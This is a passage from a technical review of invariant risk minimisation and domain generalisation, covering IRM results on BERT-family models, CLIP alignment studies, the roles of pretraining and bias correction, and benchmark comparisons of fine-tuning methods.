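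| IRMv1, $\lambda=50$ | 73.2 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda=75$ | 72.6 | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda=100$ | 70.4 | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty lowers both the classifier's accuracy and its average reliance on the name. At $\lambda=100$, however, the average reliance is low because two opposite effects partly cancel. Morgan Freeman's name in a negative review still lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, while Adam Sandler's name in a positive review now raises it by 5.1 points. Ignoring the signs, the average effect of a misleading name grows from 6.2 points at $\lambda=75$ to 10.0 points at $\lambda=100$, so the heavier penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the names.

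The unchanged reviews partly substitute for the missing ceiling. ERM scores 75.9% on them, so a classifier on the frozen features can reach at least that accuracy there. IRMv1 at $\lambda=100$ scores 71.6% on the same reviews and 67.1% when the name is misleading. The features can therefore support a better classifier on unchanged reviews than the one IRMv1 finds. The 4.3-point drop from ERM to IRMv1 on these reviews also shows that the penalty suppressed some ordinary evidence of sentiment along with the names.

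The trade-off was smaller when the names appeared in 25% of the reviews. In that setting, IRMv1 with $\lambda=50$ raised pooled accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average loss caused by a misleading name from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

### When the whole language model can change

Earlier studies used IRM to retrain the language model itself, so training could in principle have built new features. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, on natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

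They began with an artificial task for a small network, on which IRMv1 scored 100% out of distribution and ERM scored 0%. In the first test with BERT, they put a marker in front of the second sentence in real sentence pairs. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also trained a reference model without markers, which gives an upper limit on performance that the DistilBERT study lacks.

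| Model | Marker matches label in 80% (%) | In 33% (%) | Never (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, trained without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRMv1 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRMv1 recovered 4.3 points of the 9.8-point gap between ERM and the reference. BERT can evidently learn the task well without the marker, and even the ERM model scored 85.2% when the marker carried no information. So the invariant features were largely available, but IRMv1 still used the marker, which is further evidence against the strong form of the sufficiency claim.

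IRMv1's gain is much smaller here than the 58 points it reached on DistilBERT, mainly because ERM performed much better. The reference model is right about 90% of the time and the marker 80%, so the sentences were a better predictor for ERM to use. On DistilBERT, noisy labels and weaker features together made the shortcut the better predictor.

Dranker and colleagues then tested shortcuts that occur naturally in the data. For example, a negation in the second sentence often goes with "contradiction", so a model can predict the label without using the first sentence. They trained a separate model on the second sentence alone and built environments that differed in how often its confident predictions were correct. On examples where such predictions are wrong, IRMv1 scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6%, a gain of about twice its standard error over five seeds. These examples are also harder in themselves,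 since human annotators disagreed about them more often. For a second shortcut, word overlap between the two sentences, the gain was 1.5 points, well within the noise. On two outside test sets, IRMv1 did no better than ERM or did worse.

IRMv1 needed a large training set and a strong shortcut that affected many examples. When Dranker and colleagues reduced the data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training set. This looks like the pull towards zero output seen in small networks, but here it occurred in a pretrained model, after a period of training with a light penalty.

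Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, applied invariant risk minimisation to predicting missing words instead of labels. They continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, using IRM-games. This method gives each environment its own output layer and averages the layers' predictions, with no gradient penalty. Training alternates between environments, each time updating the shared network and that environment's layer.

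In one experiment, researchers swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in part of a text collection. Ordinary training removed most of the gender bias only when the swapped and unswapped parts were about equal in size. IRM-games did as well even when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the other. But IRM-games also alternates between the two parts, which gives them equal weight whatever their size. Ordinary training with equal sampling might therefore do as well, as it did for toxic comments.

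In a more natural test, Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 kinds of text, such as news and film subtitles, and tested on nine others. IRM-games lowered DistilBERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts words, from 31.5 to 30.3 on the new kinds and from 26.0 to 20.3 on the training kinds. If the method had worked mainly by discarding patterns specific to each kind of text, perplexity on the training kinds should have risen, so much of the improvement probably has another cause.

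None of this work measured whether a feature became more decodable during IRM training, so it does not show that IRM discovers new features. There are few later tests. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) used BERT to identify which of two conferences had published a paper, with periods of years as environments. IRM did best when it used only two of the four periods, which suggests that requiring invariance across all four discarded useful features. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses IRM only to interpret why varied examples of wrong reasoning help when fine-tuning a language model. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) write that nobody had adapted IRM or its relatives to text generation with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. The evidence on IRM in language therefore comes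 almost entirely from models that are small and old by current standards.

### Prompting a model for what is invariant

In his November 2026 essay, the IRM co-author Lopez-Paz also proposed a different use of invariance. His premise is that the huge and varied text collections used for pretraining probably already describe many invariant mechanisms. He cites Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, who said in 2023 that he had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information. A language model could then repeat such information without seeing the underlying data.

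If the invariant relations are already in the model, what remains is to separate them from statements that are merely common. Lopez-Paz suggests doing this with prompts:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and use that as the final answer. If nothing does, the model should decline to answer.

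For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's, with each serving as an environment. The basic procedure changes none of the model's weights, so, like IRMv1 on frozen DistilBERT, it can only select from what the model learned in pretraining. One could also fine-tune the model on the final answers.

Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM did because a written answer can expose the reasoning behind it, provided the reasoning is faithful to what the model computes. He acknowledges that perspectives from one model are not independent sources. An error found throughout the training collection would appear in every answer and look invariant.

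His essay reports no experiment. A simple test would use questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong, and compare the procedure with a majority vote over the same number of ordinary answers. The model would also have to answer correctly under some other prompt. Otherwise a failure could mean either that the model lacked the invariant relation or that the prompts did not extract it.

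## Image models pretrained on web-scale data

The models that researchers now fine-tune for image tasks learned from far more data than the ImageNet networks or DistilBERT. CLIP models typically train on at least 400 million captioned web images, including photographs, drawings and clip art of most everyday objects. If such a model already has features that identify a cow on any background and in any style, training on several environments may do little more than select which features to use.

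### Alignment between an image and its label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Pretraining moves each image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions. One can then classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by encoding a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

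Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used these vectors to measure how well pretraining had already dealt with each test image. For an image $I$ and the text $T$ of its true label, their alignment score is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\;\|f_T(T)\|},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP on all but one domain of each of five DomainBed datasets, sorted the images of the remaining domain into bins by alignment score, and measured accuracy in each bin. Accuracy was almost zero in the lowest bins and nearly perfect in the highest.

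The extreme scores exaggerate the effect, because many of the lowest come from wrong labels. In the samples that Teterwak and colleagues checked, every Office-Home image scoring below 0.05 had a wrong label, as did 65% of DomainNet images scoring that low. A model that recognises the object in a mislabelled image is marked wrong. Images scoring above 0.4 often contain the written name of the class, which CLIP can read. Teterwak and colleagues therefore discarded images scoring below 0.15 or above 0.4. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy starts to climb, and called the images above it "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining".

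The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets. MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training. MIRO penalises features that move away from the pretrained ones, and CLIPood keeps the weights and outputs close to the pretrained model's. The last row gives the accuracy of a model that was also trained on the test domain.

| Method | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) | All images (%) |
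|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

The best methods come within about 6 points of the last row on in-pretraining images but fall almost 19 points short on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. A ResNet-50 they trained from scratch with MPA averaged 28.0%, compared with 73.6% for CLIP, though CLIP also had a different architecture.

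The zero-shot row complicates this conclusion. CLIPood improves on zero-shot CLIP by 5.7 points on in-pretraining images and by 9.0 on out-of-pretraining images, so fine-tuning adds more where alignment is poor, though there is also more room for improvement there. Teterwak and colleagues counted how individual predictions changed on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. CLIPood corrected 62 of the 160 zero-shot errors on out-of-pretraining images (39%) and 70 of the 211 on in-pretraining images (33%). It also introduced 15 new errors in the out-of-pretraining set and 179 in the in-pretraining set. So on PACS, fine-tuning is no worse at correcting errors where alignment is low, and final accuracy is lower there because zero-shot CLIP has a higher error rate on those images.

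Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera dataset, fits the pessimistic reading much better. On its out-of-pretraining images, zero-shot CLIP scores 4.5%, the best fine-tuned model 24.9%, and the model trained on the test domain 83.2%. This dataset accounts for much of the average shortfall. Without it, the shortfall is only 0.4 points for CLIPood on in-pretraining images and 8.7 points for MIRO with MPA on out-of-pretraining images.

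A representation can also contain the feature when alignment is low. The score compares the image only with the direction of its label's text, and the class could be linearly decodable along another direction. Zero-shot CLIP reaches over 80% accuracy on the out-of-pretraining images of PACS and VLCS because an image can score low for its true label and still score lower for every wrong one. In low-scoring images, the labelled object tends to be small and in a busy scene, so the image vectors may mostly describe the surroundings. A linear probe could detect the object if the vectors encode it, but Teterwak and colleagues do not report one.

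### How far the finding applies to IRM

Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM. The only method they compared that has an invariance penalty is CORAL, which pushes the features' covariance to be the same in every environment. IRM doesn't require this. It requires only that the best classifier for the features be the same in every environment.

CORAL scored 0.5 points below ERM on in-pretraining images and 1.2 points below on out-of-pretraining images. If an invariance penalty could help a model learn features that pretraining had missed, we would expect CORAL to beat ERM on the out-of-pretraining images, and it didn't. But this result comes from one method with one penalty weight, so it is only indirect evidence about IRM.

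Another reason to doubt that IRM would do well here is that the highest-scoring methods all limit how far fine-tuning moves the network from its pretrained state, or average out the movement, and IRM does neither. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing CLIP's representation to be entirely domain-invariant could make it lose useful features that it learned from varied data. A similar loss may explain why IRM left the smaller networks with far worse features than ERM did on three DomainBed datasets. Applying IRM only to the final layer would avoid that loss, but would also prevent the network from learning invariant features that its pretrained representation lacks.

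### Extrapolation and bias

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining generally doesn't stop networks from relying on spurious features. If it did, it could make IRM unnecessary. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model fails on new data. The model may have to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training set, such as photographs taken at night, or the inputs may be familiar but the training data biased, as when most cows stand on grass. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

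They start from logistic regression. Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ of the feature space, which means that some features, or combinations of them, never vary during training. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every step of gradient descent stays within $W$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, training converges to

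$$\hat w = w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}} .$$

The term $w^{*}$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to $W$, and training never changes it.

A cow classifier might have three features, shape, grass and darkness, and be trained only on daytime photographs, so that darkness is always zero. ERM then leaves the weight on darkness at its pretrained value, which may be a good one if pretraining included night-time photographs. If ERM runs for long enough, the weights on shape and grass reach the same values from any start, so a good start on those weights is lost, even if pretraining had set the weight on grass to exactly zero.

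The paper does not discuss IRM, but the argument extends to it. For a linear model, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the weights only through the predictions on training inputs, so its gradient also lies in $W$. IRMv1 could reduce the weight on grass, which ERM would not do, but it could not change the weight on darkness. In this model, pretraining determines how the classifier treats new kinds of input, and the training objective determines which features it relies on among those that vary in training.

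The theorem assumes fixed features, training to convergence and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights. The last assumption fails if the features separate the classes perfectly, as they often can when labels are clean. Fine-tuning a real network also changes the features and usually stops early, so the evidence for the rule is mainly experimental.

### Testing the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds that of a model trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary data. This excludes any advantage a pretrained model has simply from being a better classifier. They compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set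 of photographs much like the original, the highest effective robustness was 1.80 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

ImageNet-V2 doesn't isolate bias, because its photographs may just be harder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore altered ImageNet in four ways. To create bias without new kinds of input, they added a tint that predicted the class in training but not at test, or changed how common each class was. To require extrapolation, they tinted only the test images or turned them upside down. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness in the two bias cases and a clear advantage in the two extrapolation cases. Making the biases stronger or weaker did not change the result.

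They also split ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons) using a classifier that estimated whether each image could have come from ImageNet. The pretrained models' advantage was much larger on the images that could not.

The feature plots in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) may seem to contradict this, but they are weaker evidence than the measured accuracies. In these two-dimensional plots for CelebA, a portrait dataset, models pretrained on ImageNet or with CLIP look invariant to a spurious attribute, while a vision transformer (ViT) does not. The plots discard most of the representation, so an attribute could be easy to decode even if it isn't visible in them.

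A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues include generalising from a small number of counterexamples, which earlier work found was how pretraining helped language models against spurious correlations. It would then be hard to predict whether pretraining should help on Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images are counterexamples.

### Why the two are complementary

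If pretraining and bias correction address different failures, using both should fix more errors than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a satellite image dataset where a model has to cope with later years and with regions that are rare in the training data. They used a pretrained CLIP network to handle the later years, and handled the rare regions by retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, a method Kirichenko and colleagues had introduced. Each improved effective robustness, and the combination improved it most. The two methods corrected sets of test images that overlapped little, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

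A second experiment used the hair-colour task from CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 images, all of women, by pairing real portraits with copies in which they had changed only the hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images instead gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also became more robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

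CLIP's features were evidently good enough for a hair-colour classifier fine-tuned without any men to work on men. But when the fine-tuning data were biased, ordinary training still produced a classifier that used gender. A method like IRM might help in that case, but these results don't show that it would, since the balanced groups and the edited portraits both remove the correlation directly.

### Test-like images in the pretraining data

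A network that does well on drawings after fine-tuning on photographs may have learned from drawings during pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* measured how much this matters for CLIP. A classifier trained to tell photographs from renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) extracted 57 million photographs from 200 million web images, at 98% precision. CLIP was then trained from scratch on these photographs and on other sets of the same size.

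| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing the renditions more than halved accuracy on renditions and slightly raised it on photographs. The proportional loss was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not make up for it. Some of the ability does carry over from photographs, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

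In the logistic-regression example, a pretrained weight on darkness is useful only if the pretraining data contained information about darkness. Much of what looks like extrapolation from the fine-tuning data may therefore be ordinary generalisation from the pretraining data.

Teterwak and colleagues tested a narrower version of the same explanation. For each test image, they found the most similar image among the 400 million in their model's pretraining data, which in some cases was an exact duplicate. Yet accuracy rose only slightly with similarity. When they split the datasets by similarity instead of alignment, accuracy differed by 1.6 points on PACS and 8.5 on Office-Home, though by 17.7 on Terra Incognita.

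The two findings are compatible. If nearly all test images have close relatives in the pretraining data, similarity to the nearest image can't separate them well, whereas removing a whole style is a much stronger intervention. An earlier attempt to clean CLIP's data by deleting images close to the test sets left at least 11 million renditions behind. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about where alignment comes from, so contamination may be one cause of high alignment. A drawing of a dog probably scores well because the pretraining data included many captioned drawings of dogs.

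Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for the same problem in ImageNet pretraining. They compared ERM on the final layer alone with ERM on the whole network. On Office-Home, training only the final layer of a ResNet-50 was better (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, the two were about equal on photographs, but training the whole network was much better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%). In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the less training the whole network helped.

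Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet leaks information about the test domains. Training on several environments also helped. Fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons with ERM, which has no invariance penalty, improved accuracy on sketches by 31 points. ERM must have made the relevant features either more decodable or much easier for the final layer to find, and sketches were the domain for which pretraining had supplied the least.

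For fairer comparisons, they propose training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without class labels. With such networks, training the whole network was always better on average than training only the final layer. This may mean there was less leakage, or only that self-supervised features are less suited to a linear classifier. They also propose testing each trained model on several domains, because settings tuned with test data are harder to fit to several domains than to one. Using two test domains instead of one reduced the advantage from such tuning by 24% to 53%.

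### IRM on different pretrained networks

Yu and colleagues also compare IRM and ERM directly across pretrained networks. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised methods. Their averages cover PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, a set of photographs whose environments are backgrounds such as grass, rock and water.

| Pretrained network | Average: ERM (%) | Average: IRM (%) | DomainNet: ERM (%) | DomainNet: IRM (%) | NICO++: ERM (%) | NICO++: IRM (%) |
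|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 69.6 | 67.5 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

IRM trails ERM by 2.1 points in the first row and by 0.2 in each of the other two. The smaller gap can't be attributed to pretraining, because most of the first row's scores come from DomainBed's own leaderboard, while Yu and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet for the other two rows. DomainNet accounts for most of the 2.1-point gap.

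NICO++ allows a better comparison because Yu and colleagues ran it themselves with all three networks. It also resembles the problem of cows on grass more closely than datasets that vary in artistic style do. IRM stays within 0.4 points of ERM on NICO++, whether ERM scores 71% or 80%, so the penalty helps no more with a representation that supports nearly nine points higher accuracy. One likely reason is that they chose settings using data from the training environments, which tends to make IRM behave like ERM, as it did on Colored MNIST.

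All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so this comparison stops well short of web scale.

### Whether specialised methods still help on stronger networks

For methods other than IRM, the evidence extends to CLIP and DINOv2, a self-supervised model pretrained on a large collection of images without captions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a variant of ERM that adds information about the environment to the representation, which is nearly the opposite of what IRM does. On PACS, the variant's advantage over ordinary ERM shrank as the models grew and was marginal for the largest. Part of this must be a ceiling effect, because ordinary ERM with a linear classifier already averaged 95.0% on the smallest CLIP model and 98.6% on the largest, where any method could gain at most 1.4 points.

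*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on networks of different strength, using a linear classifier on frozen features as the baseline. RISE and VL2V train a network to imitate CLIP.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16, ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, frozen features | 64.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
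| MIRO | 65.9 | – | 73.7 |
| RISE | 68.3 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| VL2V | 68.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Text-anchored method | 75.4 | 79.5 | 86.3 |

RISE and VL2V beat the linear classifier by 4.3 points on the weakest network. On CLIP, VL2V's advantage falls to 2.0 points and RISE is 4.2 points behind. Both methods train a network to imitate CLIP, so a network that is already CLIP has little to gain from them. MIRO brings in no outside knowledge, so its change from 1.9 points ahead to 2.0 points behind is better evidence that gains shrink on stronger networks. Lyou and colleagues saw the same tendency on other strong networks, including DINOv2.

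Their own method is a clear exception, leading by 10.6 to 12.2 points on all three networks. It assigns each class a fixed target vector, CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Training pulls images towards their class's vector and bunches images of the same class together, whichever environment they come from. With a ResNet-50 on DomainNet, adding the bunching term to the basic loss raised accuracy from 35.5% to 57.6%. The meaning of the text matters less on easier tasks such as Office-Home, where text vectors gave 79.0%, random vectors 76.6% and the linear classifier 68.4%.

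The method's 75.8% on DomainNet with CLIP is higher than the 70.4% that Teterwak and colleagues measured after fine-tuning a similar network on the test domain as well. So plain fine-tuning, even with data from the test domain, left much to gain from a strong representation. The method achieved this gain through compression, without comparing environments. Similarly, IB-ERM did better on COCO and Terra Incognita without IRM's penalty than with it. But training changes the whole image encoder, so the gain may come from selecting existing features better, learning new ones, or both.

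Gains from other methods don't always shrink when the pretrained network is stronger. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) trains a separate model on each environment and merges them. The merged model beats ERM by 4.1 points with a weaker CLIP network and 4.7 with a stronger one.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They used a fixed architecture for each task, so they did not directly test the effect of a stronger network. For recognising actions in video, with pretrained video and audio networks, the best specialised method beat ERM by at most 5.6 points when training on several environments. The largest gain, 8.3 points, came on the task with the simplest network, a small four-layer convolutional one used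 to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound. ERM scored 69.9% on that task and a model trained on the test environment scored 99.9%, so specialised training still left most of the gap.
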